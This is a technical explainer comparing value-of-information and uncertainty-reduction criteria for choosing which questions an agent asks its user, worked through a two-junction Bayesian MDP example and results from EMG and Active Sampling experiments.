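# Value of information and uncertainty reduction as criteria for choosing queries in sequential decision problems

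## An agent that can ask before it acts

Query selection is the problem of deciding which question an agent should ask its user when it is unsure how to act and cannot ask about everything. The agent may be a robot, a program that recommends flats or a software assistant that books travel. Its task takes many steps, and the user can supply some of the information it lacks about what the user wants or how the world responds. Two rules dominate the literature. Under the first, the agent asks the question whose answer it expects to increase the value of its behaviour most. Under the second, it asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most about which behaviour is right.

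In his doctoral thesis, *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, Cohn (2016) imagines a web assistant that recommends housing in Boston and is highly uncertain how its user feels about high altitudes. Asking about altitude would considerably reduce its uncertainty about the user but would not improve its recommendations, because altitude hardly matters within Boston. Agents built on large language models now use versions of both criteria, value of information and uncertainty reduction. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that such an agent ask only when the expected improvement in the task justifies the user's time and effort, while *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a clarifying question by how far it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal.

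Answering an agent's questions takes the user's attention, so the agent should get as much as possible out of each one. Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) start from this premise in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*. Recent measurements suggest that agents can ask few questions and still keep most of their reward. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, ran eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. They counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. Limiting the agents to between one and three questions reduced the attention used by 36 to 73% and kept 86 to 94% of the reward they earned without a limit. How often a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. Attention is even scarcer when one person oversees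 several agents, because the agents' questions compete with each other. For this case, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that no policy that looks at each task separately is optimal.

### Acting over many steps

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. At every step the agent observes its state, acts, moves to a new state and collects a reward. A policy π is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value from a state s is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

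V(π, s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

The discount factor determines how much future rewards count toward the agent's objective. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value when γ = 0.99, but only about a ten-millionth when γ = 0.2. A question about a distant state can therefore be useful under one discount factor and pointless under another in otherwise identical problems.

The rest of the discussion uses one small example. An agent leaves a start state and reaches junction J with probability 0.9 or junction K with probability 0.1, and it has no control over which. At either junction it turns left or right, and the journey ends. At each junction the user prefers one direction, which is worth 10, and the other is worth 0. The discount factor can be 1 because every journey is short and certain to end. An agent that knew the user's preferences would collect 10 every time.

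### A belief over possible models

The agent in the example does not know them. It believes that the user prefers left at J with probability 0.8 and left at K with probability 0.5, and it treats the two preferences as independent. Four reward functions are possible. The two in which the user prefers left at J have probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 each, and the two in which the user prefers right at J have probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 each. These four probabilities make up the agent's belief, usually written ψ. An MDP with a belief over its unknown parts is a Bayesian MDP.

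The agent may also be uncertain about the transition function. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an online shop that does not know how customers will respond to the products it suggests. One reason they give for keeping a full distribution over the possibilities is that it lets the shop calculate the value of learning more. A single best guess would not allow this because it represents no uncertainty about the customers.

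An agent that does not know which model is true can choose the policy with the highest average value, weighting each model by its probability. This policy is called Bayes-optimal. When only the rewards are uncertain, finding it takes no more planning than solving an ordinary MDP. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the agent can average the reward functions and plan for the average. This works because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so its average value across the reward functions equals its value under the average reward.

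In the example, the average reward is 8 for left at J, 2 for right at J, and 5 for either direction at K. The Bayes-optimal policy turns left at J and may turn either way at K. Its expected value from the start is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.7.

Cohn notes that when transitions are uncertain, the shortcut is exact if the agent can never return to a state it has visited, and is otherwise an approximation. On a path with loops, the same unknown probability can enter the value several times, and the value is then no longer linear in that probability.

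### Questions as evidence

For the purpose of choosing, a question reduces to a table of probabilities. Cohn defines a query q by how likely each answer j is under each possible model ω, which he writes Pr(q = j | ω). Two questions with different wording and the same table are the same query. The table fixes everything that an answer can do to the belief, by way of Bayes' rule:

ψ(ω | q = j) = Pr(q = j | ω) ψ(ω) / Σ Pr(q = j | ω′) ψ(ω′)

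The denominator sums over all models ω′ and equals the probability that the agent assigns to answer j before asking.

Suppose the agent asks which way the user would turn at J, and the user answers truthfully. The answer "right" has probability 1 under the two reward functions that favour right at J and probability 0 under the other two. If the user answers "right", the probabilities of the two reward functions that favour left at J drop from 0.4 each to 0. Dividing the remaining two probabilities, 0.1 each, by their sum of 0.2 raises them to 0.5 each. The agent's belief that the user prefers left at J falls from 0.8 to 0. Its belief about K stays at 0.5 because the two preferences are independent.

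Queries differ in what they ask and how directly the answers bear on the unknown quantities. A transition query asks for the probabilities of the next states when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A reward query asks what reward the agent would receive on entering a given state. Cohn assumes that the user answers both perfectly, and concedes that this is somewhat unrealistic, but such answers are easy to process. The agent can keep a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state and action. This is a distribution over probability distributions, and its parameters work like counts of past observations. An answer replaces one of these Dirichlet distributions with the true probabilities and leaves the others unchanged.

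An action query asks which action the user would take in a given state, even one the agent may never reach. Cohn and colleagues consider this a natural question to ask a person, and for a driving task they suggest showing the user a simulated video clip or an annotated picture. The answer is less direct evidence about rewards, because the agent has to infer which rewards would make the chosen action attractive. One answer can also change the agent's beliefs about many states. For example, a driver who would change lanes to avoid tailgating in one traffic scene has revealed something about every scene with a car close ahead. Separate Dirichlet distributions cannot represent these links between states, so for action queries Cohn instead uses a finite list of candidate reward functions, each with a probability.

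In a comparison query, the agent shows the user two trajectories, or complete courses of behaviour, and asks which is better. The answer gives information only about the points where the two differ. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, illustrate this with a robot that can cross a rug or go round it. Both routes end at the goal, so the user's choice is informative about the rug but not the goal. In the two-junction example, the agent can ask about J with an action query ("Which way would you turn at J?") or a comparison query between the two routes through J. Both queries have the same table of answer probabilities.

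### Users who make mistakes

The example assumes truthful answers, but people misread questions and choose carelessly. The most common way to allow for this comes from Ramachandran and Amir, who were working on inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring someone's rewards from watching them act. Let Q∗(s, a, r) be the value of taking action a in state s and behaving optimally from then on, when the reward function is r. The probability that the user picks a is then

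P(a | r; s) = exp(αQ∗(s, a, r)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the available actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Cohn and colleagues use this formula for answers to action queries.

The parameter α represents how much the agent trusts the user's answers. At J the two directions differ in value by 10. With α = 0 the user's answer is a coin toss, and the agent learns nothing from it. With α = 0.2 the user names the preferred direction with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. With α = 1 the user errs about once in 22,000 answers. If α = 0.2 and the agent initially assigns probability 0.8 to the user preferring left at J, the answer "right" has two possible explanations. Either the user prefers left and made an error, with weight 0.8 × 0.12, or the user prefers right and answered correctly, with weight 0.2 × 0.88. The agent's belief in left falls to 0.35,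 whereas a truthful user's answer would have reduced it to zero.

Because α multiplies value, most mistakes under this model are ones that lose little value. If the two directions at J differed by 1 instead of 10, the same user would name the better one only 55% of the time. That seems right for a careless user, but less so for one who has misunderstood the consequences of the choice.

The model also treats repeated answers as independent. A second "right" at J would lower the belief in left from 0.35 to about 0.07, but a person who misread the question the first time may well misread it again. An agent that relies on the formula will therefore overestimate what it can learn by asking the same question twice.

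A very high α can also cause problems when the user's answers are inconsistent with every reward function on the agent's list, for instance because the list leaves out something the user cares about. A confident agent would then judge every candidate nearly impossible and choose among them based on tiny differences in how poorly they explain the answers. Cohn and colleagues recommend a lower α in such cases.

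Jeon and colleagues extended the same idea well beyond action queries. They treat comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even the act of switching a robot off as choices from a set of options, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. Their parameter β plays the part of α. For a comparison between trajectories ξ₁ and ξ₂, the user picks the first with probability

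exp(βr(ξ₁)) / [exp(βr(ξ₁)) + exp(βr(ξ₂))]

which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. As β grows without limit, the answer turns into a hard constraint: the agent keeps the reward functions under which the chosen option is at least as good as the alternative, and discards the others. The truthful answers at the junctions are this limiting case. The framework is still in use, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which applies it to demonstrations and comparisons alike.

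### Measuring doubt and measuring loss

Comparing the two rules calls for a measure of uncertainty and a measure of how well the agent ends up behaving. For the former the literature uses Shannon's entropy. If a quantity can take several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of one bit, and a variable whose value is already known has an entropy of zero. The user's preference at J has probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so its entropy is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it would still be 0.72 bits if the preferred direction at J were worth 10,000 instead of 10.

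The usual measure of behaviour is policy loss, the value the agent loses by following its own policy instead of the user's, measured by the user's true rewards. Ramachandran and Amir define it over all states together. Cohn and colleagues measure it from the agent's current state, so a mistake in a state the agent will probably never visit counts for little. The rest of this report uses their definition. An experimenter who has fixed the true rewards can compute policy loss exactly, but the agent doesn't know those rewards and can only compute the expected loss under ψ.

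At the start of the example, the user's own policy would earn 10 and the agent's Bayes-optimal policy has an expected value of 7.7, so the expected policy loss is 2.3. Before setting out, the agent may choose one junction, J or K, to ask the user about, and the user will answer truthfully. An answer about either junction would reduce both the expected loss and the entropy.

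## The value a question is expected to add

At the start of the two-junction journey the agent expects to lose 2.3. The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question is the part of that loss that the agent expects the answer to remove. To calculate it, the agent goes through the possible answers before asking. For each one it updates its belief and finds the best policy under the new belief. It then averages the values of these policies, weighting each by the probability of the answer that leads to it, and subtracts the value it already expects without asking:

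EVOI(q) = Σ Pr(q = j) V∗(ψ | q = j) − V∗(ψ)

Here V∗(ψ) is the expected value of the Bayes-optimal policy under the belief ψ, starting from the agent's current state. The sum runs over the answers j, and ψ | q = j is the belief after answer j.

If the agent asks about J, it will take whichever direction the user names and earn 10 there, but it will still have to guess at K. Its expected value after either answer is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, so the EVOI is 9.5 − 7.7 = 1.8. A question about K leaves the value at J at 8 and raises the value at K from 5 to 10, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2 and an EVOI of 0.5. An agent that knew both preferences would earn 10, so perfect information is worth 2.3, and no question about the user's preferences can be worth more. If the agent can ask only one question, it should ask about J.

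The idea goes back to the engineer Ronald Howard, who published his theory of information value in 1966. He considered a company that bids for a contract without knowing the lowest competing bid, and imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal it. The information is worth the company's expected profit with the information minus its expected profit without it. Cohn applies the same subtraction to policies in an MDP.

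An agent that only has to rank questions can skip subtracting the present value V∗(ψ), because it is the same for every question. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, call the remaining term the posterior expected utility and point out that the question that maximises it also maximises EVOI. In the example, the question with the higher posterior expected utility (9.5 rather than 8.2) also has the higher EVOI (1.8 rather than 0.5).

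### Why EVOI is never negative

Before asking, the agent's best policy is to turn left at J and, say, left at K. Suppose it asked about J but kept this policy whatever the user answered. After "left", the policy would be worth 9.5. After "right", it would be worth 0.5, because the agent would knowingly take the wrong turn at J. The agent expects the answer "left" with probability 0.8, so the average is 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 7.7, the same as the value without asking. No question changes the expected value of a fixed policy, because the agent's possible beliefs after the answer average out to its current belief.

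After each answer, the agent can switch to whichever policy is best under the new belief. The old policy is still one of the candidates, so the agent's choice is at least as good as the old policy after every answer, and therefore on average. Cohn gets the result in one line from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. EVOI is zero when the old policy remains optimal after every possible answer.

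This guarantee holds on average under the agent's own belief and its model of how the user answers. A careless user who prefers left may say "right" and send the agent the wrong way, and an agent that overrates its user's accuracy can lose value on average by acting on the answers. EVOI also doesn't account for the time, effort or money spent on asking.

Expected Myopic Gain (EMG), the algorithm that picks the query with the highest EVOI, starts from a slightly different formula. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, first define the gain from a single answer. Let V(π, ψ) be the expected value of policy π under belief ψ, let π₀ be the best policy before the question, and let πⱼ be the best policy after answer j. The gain is

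Gain(q, j) = V(πⱼ, ψ | q = j) − V(π₀, ψ | q = j)

Both terms use the new belief, because comparing the agent's expected value after the answer with its expected value before asking can make a useful answer look harmful. For example, the careless user with α = 0.2 names the preferred direction about 88% of the time. If this user answers "right" at J, the agent's belief in left drops to 0.35. The agent will now turn right, and its expected value is 6.34, which is less than the 7.7 it expected before asking. The answer was still worth having, because the old policy is worth only 3.66 under the new belief, so the gain is 2.68.

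The answer "left" would have gained nothing, since the agent would have turned left anyway. The probability of "right" is a little over 0.27, so the expected gain from asking this user about J is about 0.73. This is also the EVOI, because over the possible answers the first term of the gain averages to the value after asking, and the second averages to V∗(ψ), by the argument about keeping the old policy.

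User mistakes reduce the value of some questions more than others. If the user names the preferred direction with probability c at either junction, the question about J is worth 9(c − 0.8) for c above 0.8, and the question about K is worth c − 0.5. At 88% accuracy, the question about J is still worth more, 0.72 compared with 0.38, but below about 84% the question about K is worth more. At 80% or less, the question about J is worth nothing, because even the answer "right" would not overturn the agent's initial belief of 0.8 in left.

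### One question, and no learning afterwards

Cohn states two conditions, which he calls the myopic conditions, under which the question with the highest EVOI is the best one to ask. The agent must ask exactly one question, in its current state, before it takes any action, and once it has the answer, it must never learn anything else that would change its belief. These conditions suffice because an agent whose belief will never change again can do no better than follow the Bayes-optimal policy for that belief. V∗(ψ | q = j) is therefore the value it should expect after answer j, and the best single question is the one with the highest average of these values.

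Assumptions of this kind are common in work on the value of information. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, describe how decision analysts and designers of expert systems assume that only one more test will follow, even when many could, because the exact calculation over every possible sequence of tests is intractable. EMG leaves out later queries, but it counts all the rewards that the new policy will collect, however far off.

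Assuming that the agent will learn nothing later also simplifies planning, because a policy then needs only one action for each state, rather than one for every combination of state and belief.

The two-junction journey meets this condition because it ends before the agent can use anything it learns on the way. The condition would fail if the agent made the same journey many times and saw its reward each time. Its first visit to a junction would then reveal the user's preference there, and it would make no further mistakes at that junction. Over n journeys, with no discounting, a question about J beforehand saves 2 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ) and a question about K saves 5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). For a single journey, these are the 1.8 and 0.5 given earlier. From five journeys onward, the question about K is worth more, because without it the agent is more likely to make a mistake on its first visit to K than it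 would be at J. An EVOI calculation that ignored later learning would multiply 1.8 and 0.5 by n, so it would still favor the question about J.

Waiting to ask can help too. If the agent could save its one question until it reached a junction, it would always ask about the right junction and always earn 10. The question would then be worth 2.3, as much as perfect information.

### Planning for the average reward

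Computing EVOI requires solving a separate planning problem for each possible answer, which can be slow. When only the rewards are uncertain, though, each problem is an ordinary MDP. Ramachandran and Amir's result, that the optimal policy for the average reward function is Bayes-optimal, still holds after an answer, so the agent can update the probabilities of its candidate reward functions, average the functions with the new probabilities, and plan for the result. For example, after the careless user answers "right", the average reward at J is about 3.5 for left and 6.5 for right.

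The agent has to average the reward functions rather than their parameters. Cohn and colleagues show that the two methods agree when the reward is linear in the parameters but may differ otherwise. Suppose a hazard is equally likely to be at the left or the right edge of a room. Its average position is the middle, where the agent knows there is no hazard. The average reward function instead puts half the penalty at each edge, and an agent that plans with it will stay away from both.

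With uncertain transitions, averaging can fail outright. Suppose an agent can either take a certain reward of 8 or try a door with a reward of 10 behind it. Each attempt opens the door with an unknown probability p, and after a failure the agent is back where it started and can try again. With γ = 0.9, the policy of trying until the door opens is worth

10p / (1 − 0.9(1 − p))

The agent considers p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 equally likely. The policy is worth about 5.3 if p = 0.1 and 9.9 if p = 0.9, or 7.6 on average. But in a model that uses the average probability, p = 0.5, the same policy is worth 9.1. An agent that planned with that model would try the door, although it would do better to take the 8.

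The loop causes the error, because p affects every attempt. Without loops, planning for the average model is exact as long as the agent's beliefs about the different probabilities are independent, because the average of their product then equals the product of their averages. Cohn's separate Dirichlet distributions meet this condition. Even with loops, Cohn and colleagues found the approximation generally good in tests on small cases.

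### Reach, stakes and delay

For a junction with two directions and a truthful user, EVOI breaks down into four factors. Let d be the probability that the agent reaches the junction, t the number of steps before it does, D the difference in value between the two directions, and p the agent's belief that the user prefers left. If the agent's choices do not affect whether it gets there, then

EVOI = γᵗ × d × D × min(p, 1 − p)

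The last factor is the probability that the agent's current choice is wrong. The product is 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.8 for J and 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5 for K. K's product is smaller, even though the agent is much less sure about K, because the agent will probably never go there.

Changing any of the other factors can reverse the order. With everything else fixed, the question about K becomes the better one if the agent reaches K with a probability above about 0.29 (and J correspondingly less often), or if the preferred direction at K is worth more than 36 instead of 10. Delay can also reverse the order when the agent reaches K at once but J only later. With γ = 0.9, J has to be 13 steps away before the agent should ask about K, but with γ = 0.2 a single step is enough.

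In most problems the agent has some control over where it goes, so an answer can change which states it visits as well as what it does in them. A question about a distant reward is worth little if the agent would end up in the same place whatever the answer, and more if it could steer towards a good reward or away from a bad one.

### EMG on a tree and a grid

In the paper that introduced EMG, Cohn and colleagues tested it on two problems small enough to compare the query it chose with every alternative. In the "tree", the agent starts at state 0, moves to state 1 or 2, and then moves to one of four end states. The "grid" has nine states, and the agent can return to earlier ones. The agent knew the rewards when its queries were about transitions, and vice versa. In the transition-query version of the tree, two end states had rewards of 0.4 and 1, and all other states had a reward of 0. In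 that version of the grid, the goal had a reward of 1, and two other states had penalties of 10 and 2.

The agent began with a uniform prior over the unknown probabilities. The experimenters drew 10,000 complete MDPs from this prior. They used each MDP to determine the answer to the agent's question, then measured how much more reward the agent's new policy obtained in that MDP than its old policy. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

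EMG was compared with a randomly chosen question and with two benchmarks that rely on hindsight. The "best fixed" question is the one with the highest average value over the MDPs drawn. The "omniscient" method picks the best question for each MDP separately, which no real agent could do.

| Query and domain | EMG | Random | Omniscient | Best fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition, tree | 0.0202 | 0.0137 | 0.0473 | 0.0203 |
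| Transition, grid | 0.715 | 0.382 | 3.12 | 0.740 |
| Reward, tree | 0.0576 | 0.0530 | 0.127 | 0.0586 |
| Reward, grid | 1.23 | 0.851 | 4.04 | 1.34 |

For transition queries in the grid, EMG's question was worth nearly twice as much as a random one and came within 4% of the best fixed question's value. Its advantage over a random question was smallest for reward queries in the tree, at about 9%.

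The questions EMG selected fit the factors above. For transitions in the tree, its question was about an action in state 2. The agent is as likely to pass through state 1 as through state 2, but state 2 leads to the larger reward. Knowing more about state 0 would also help the agent reach the larger reward, but only by making it less likely to reach the smaller one. In the grid, EMG's question was about the state on the best route to the goal where a misstep does the most harm. For rewards in the tree, its question was about state 3, which the agent can most easily reach if the reward there turns out to be high and most easily avoid if it turns out to be low.

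The experiment met both myopic conditions, so theory already predicted that EMG would choose the best question on average. The experiment therefore tested EMG's approximations. EMG estimated its averages from samples, and in the grid it planned for the average model even though the grid has loops. In the tree, it came within 2% of the best fixed question for both query types. The grid result is harder to judge because the four actions in the state that EMG asks about look identical beforehand, while the best fixed question is picked after seeing which action happened to do best in the draw. Cohn acknowledges in his thesis that the evidence is less clear in the grid than in the tree. The test MDPs also came from the agent's own prior, so the results provide little evidence about an agent whose prior is badly wrong.

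Cohn and colleagues then relaxed the conditions. In one experiment, the agent asked its question and then unexpectedly received the answers to one or two random ones. EMG still came within 2% of the best fixed question in every case, even though that benchmark took the extra answers into account. But the extra answers were random, and they concede that EMG would do much worse if the agent were certain to learn later exactly what it had asked about.

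In another experiment the agent could wait before asking. It acted instead of asking as long as every possible answer to its proposed question would lead to the same next action. In the grid, this rule raised the value of a transition query from 0.715 to 0.869, while waiting for a random time raised it to 0.750. For reward queries the rule made no difference, and random waiting lowered the value from 1.23 to 1.18, because information about rewards is useful from the first step.

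### The highest price for one question

EVOI is measured in the same units as reward, so it is also the most reward an agent should give up for an answer. In the two-junction example, that limit is 1.8 for a question about J and 0.5 for one about K. When questions differ in cost, an agent using EMG asks the one with the largest difference between EVOI and cost, and asks nothing if no difference is positive. If a question about J cost 1.5 because the user had to watch a long video, and a question about K cost 0.1, the agent should ask about K, for a net gain of 0.4 instead of 0.3. Vendrov and colleagues likewise suggest using EVOI to decide when a recommender system should stop asking questions.

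The calculation requires measuring the user's attention in units of reward. EVOI does not provide that conversion, so someone has to decide how many wrong turns a minute of the user's time is worth.

The agent must also avoid overestimating EVOI, or it will pay too much for answers. Over 100 runs, EMG predicted an average gain of 0.0212 for transition queries in the tree, close to the measured 0.0202. But the prediction was much too high when the agent was going to receive other information anyway. EMG's question added only 0.0164 when one free random answer was to follow, and 0.0121 when two were. EMG still predicted 0.0212 in both cases, so it would have accepted a price well above the answer's value.

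An agent can have reason to delay a question if asking it subtracts a lot from its payoff. If asking subtracts 3, the agent in the example should not ask before it sets out. If it reaches J, it should still not ask, because the answer is then worth 10 − 8 = 2. If it reaches K, it should ask, because the answer is worth 5.

### Two other values of information

Reinforcement learning has a closely related quantity, the value of perfect information (VPI), for agents that have no user to ask and learn by trying actions. Such an agent is unsure of the value of each action, meaning the reward it would receive by taking the action now and behaving optimally afterwards. VPI is the expected gain from learning one action's true value. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) introduced it, and *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) extended the approach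 to agents that learn a model of their environment.

Learning this value helps only if it changes the agent's choice. If the action is not the current favourite, its true value x has to exceed the expected value of the favourite, and the gain is the difference. If it is the favourite, x has to fall below the expected value of the runner-up, and the gain is again the difference. In all other cases the gain is zero. Averaging over the possible values gives

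VPI(s, a) = ∫ Gain(x) Pr(q = x) dx

where q is the unknown value of action a in state s. The agent then takes the action with the highest sum of expected value and VPI. The agent pays for information by passing up a better-looking action, whereas an agent with a user pays with the user's attention.

At J, left has an expected value of 8 and right has 2. The true value of right is 10 with probability 0.2, and learning this would gain 10 − 8 = 2, so the VPI of right is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The VPI of left is also 0.4. The agent adds each action's VPI to its expected value, compares 8.4 with 2.4, and turns left. But an answer from the user at J is worth 2, five times either VPI. VPI leaves the expected values of the other actions unchanged, even though left is worth nothing if right is worth 10. EVOI accounts for this by updating the whole belief.

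Dearden and colleagues describe VPI as an upper bound on the short-term value of exploring an action, and *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) repeats the point. A single trial usually reveals less than the action's exact value, so the bound is reasonable when a trial of one action reveals nothing about the others. The bound fails at J because one trial of either direction reveals the value of both. Decision analysts also use the term more broadly for the value of learning everything unknown, which is 2.3 in the example.

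A different criterion, also called "value of information", comes from the information theorist Stratonovich. It measures how far an agent can reduce its average loss when it chooses actions using only a limited number of bits of information about its state. With few bits, the agent has to take the same action in many states, but it can tailor its action more closely to each state as the limit rises. *Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes using an Uncertainty-Based Value-of-Information Criterion* (Sledge, Emigh and Príncipe, 2018) uses this criterion to guide exploration, varying the limit during learning to control how finely the agent searches the space of policies.

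The two-junction example shows that this criterion can assign a positive value to information even when no question is worth asking. Suppose the agent already knows that the user prefers left at J and right at K. If it must turn the same way at both junctions, its best policy is to turn left, which earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. Letting the turn depend on the junction takes about 0.47 bits, the entropy of a variable with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and raises the value to 10. By this criterion, the 0.47 bits are worth 1. The EVOI of either question is zero because the agent already knows the answers.

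## Uncertainty about what

The other rule, to reduce uncertainty as much as possible, is incomplete until it specifies what the uncertainty is about. Published criteria use the entropy of at least four things: the agent's model, the user's answer, the optimal action in one state, and the optimal policy as a whole. Two agents with the same belief and the same list of questions can therefore ask different questions, even though both minimise uncertainty.

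### Four entropies

In the two-junction example, the entropy of the model is the entropy of the belief ψ over the four reward functions, which is 1.72 bits. Because the two preferences are independent, this is the sum of 0.72 bits for J and 1 bit for K.

To find the entropy of the optimal action in a state, the agent groups the reward functions by their optimal action in that state and adds up the probabilities in each group. At J the entropy is again 0.72 bits, and at K it is 1 bit.

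To measure uncertainty about the optimal policy, the agent groups the reward functions by which complete policy is optimal under each. Cohn defines decision entropy, for any set of alternatives, as the entropy of the probabilities that each alternative has the highest value. In the example, each reward function has a different optimal policy, so the decision entropy is also 1.72 bits.

The entropy of the answer measures how unsure the agent is about what the user will reply. If the user is truthful, this entropy is 0.72 bits for the question about J and 1 bit for the question about K, the same as the entropies of the optimal actions.

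Several of these figures coincide only because the example contains nothing irrelevant to the decision. Suppose a toll gate stands between the start and the junctions, and passing it reduces the user's reward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 units, each with probability 0.25. The entropy of the model rises by 2 bits to 3.72, but the decision entropy stays at 1.72 because every journey passes the gate and no optimal policy depends on the toll. A question about the toll has an answer entropy of 2 bits, more than a question about either junction. The answer would remove more than half of the uncertainty about the model but none of the uncertainty about what to do, and the question's EVOI is zero.

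Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point with a state in which only one action is available. That action is optimal under every reward function, so the agent knows what to do there however little it knows about the rewards. Lopes et al. distinguish two sources of uncertainty. The first remains even if the agent knows the user's whole policy, because many reward functions lead to the same policy. For example, doubling every reward never changes which policy is optimal. The second comes from states where the agent does not yet know what the user would do, and asking about those states can remove it.

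If the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, the model determines the optimal policy, and the policy determines the action in each state. Decision entropy is therefore at most the entropy of the model, and the entropy of the action in one state is at most decision entropy. Answer entropy can fall anywhere in this order, because some of it can come from the user. If the agent asked the user to toss a fair coin and report the result, the answer would have one bit of entropy but would tell the agent nothing about its task.

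### Active Sampling

Lopes and colleagues based their method, Active Sampling (AS), on uncertainty about actions. The agent knows the transition probabilities, has a belief over reward functions, and can ask an action query about any state.

The agent begins by solving the MDP once for each candidate reward function. Each solution is a policy that gives every action in every state a probability: 1 for a single best action, 0 for a worse one, and equal shares for actions that tie. For a given state s and action a, the agent now has one such probability per reward function. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into m equal intervals, or bins, and adds up its belief in the reward functions that put the probability of a in each bin. Let μₛₐ(k) be the total for bin k. The entropy of these totals shows how far the reward functions disagree about a, and the average over all the actions is the state's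 mean entropy:

H̄(s) = −(1/|A|) Σₐ Σₖ μₛₐ(k) log₂ μₛₐ(k)

where |A| is the number of actions. The agent asks about the state with the highest mean entropy, updates its belief with the answer and starts again. Lopes and colleagues use bins because a policy's action probabilities can in general take any value between 0 and 1, and the continuous version of entropy lacks some of the useful properties of Shannon's.

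At junction J, turning left has probability 1 under reward functions with a total belief of 0.8, and probability 0 under the rest. With ten bins, the top bin therefore gets 0.8 and the bottom bin 0.2, for an entropy of 0.722 bits. Turning right swaps the two values and has the same entropy, so the mean entropy of J is 0.722 bits. The same steps give 1 bit for junction K. The start state scores zero because the agent has no choice there. AS selects the question about K, although the EVOI of that question is 0.5 and the EVOI of the question about J is 1.8.

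Cohn and colleagues point out that mean entropy ignores how likely the agent is to reach a state and how much value it would lose by taking a wrong action there. AS would still query K if the agent got there on only one journey in a million, or if the two directions differed in value by only 0.001.

The averaging and the binning also have side effects. A junction with four exits, each equally likely to be the right one, has an action entropy of 2 bits. But AS scores each exit separately, and a one-in-four chance has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the junction's mean entropy is 0.81 bits and K still ranks first. The problems that Lopes and colleagues tested offered the same actions in every state, so the anomaly did not arise in this form. Binning can also cause indifference to be counted as uncertainty. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user prefers left at some junction and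 that the user does not care. Turning left then has probability 1 under half of the belief and 0.5 under the other half. These values fall in different bins, so the junction scores 1 bit, as much as K, even though left is optimal in both cases.

In the simplest test, the agent had to find the peak of a curve by moving left or right along 21 points from −1 to 1. It began with demonstrations for the three points at each end, so the peak could be anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8. AS asked about 0, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. After these four answers, the agent had the optimal policy. Each query roughly halved the range where the peak could lie, because the agent is least sure which way to move near the middle of that range.

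Lopes and colleagues then compared AS with randomly chosen questions on two larger problems, averaging over 50 trials. On a 15 × 15 grid with one goal at an unknown position, AS reached the same error with about a third as many answers. On a 10 × 10 grid where every square had its own unknown reward, AS had no apparent advantage. When there is a single goal, one answer about which way to go rules out many goal positions, which helps determine the action in many other squares. When each square has an independent reward, an answer gives little information about other squares. Lopes and colleagues measured how far the learned policy differed from the user's but not how much reward the agent lost as a result, so the results do not show how valuable the answers were.

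Both grid tests used a faster version of AS that considers only reward functions close to the most likely one. Lopes and colleagues warn that this version may misrepresent a belief with several peaks. If two very different reward functions fit the answers equally well, an agent that samples only reward functions near one of them will look certain in states where the two disagree.

### The highest uncertainty and the largest reduction

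AS asks about the state where uncertainty is highest, which need not be the state where an answer would reduce total uncertainty most. Suppose the road beyond J has two more junctions, and the user prefers the same direction at all three. AS gives each of them a score of 0.72 and still asks about K, but an answer about J would settle all three. Summed over all states, that answer would remove 3 × 0.72 ≈ 2.17 bits of entropy, while an answer about K would remove 1 bit.

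Decision entropy counts the doubt about the three linked junctions only once, so a question about J still removes 0.72 bits and a question about K still removes 1 bit. An agent therefore asks about K if it minimises decision entropy, but about J if it minimises the total over states. The total is closer to a count of mistakes, because an agent that is wrong about J will take three wrong turns.

The same distinction arises in classification. Roy and McCallum, in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, wanted to train a program to sort documents using as few labelled examples as possible. A common method is to request the label of the document the program is least sure about. They argue that this often fails because it picks outliers, whose labels do not help with most documents. Their method tries each possible label for each candidate document, retrains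 the program, and estimates its error on the other documents, using either the entropy of its predictions or a second measure. It then requests the label of the document that gives the lowest expected error across its possible labels. On two real collections of documents, it sometimes reached high accuracy with a quarter of the labelled examples that competing methods needed.

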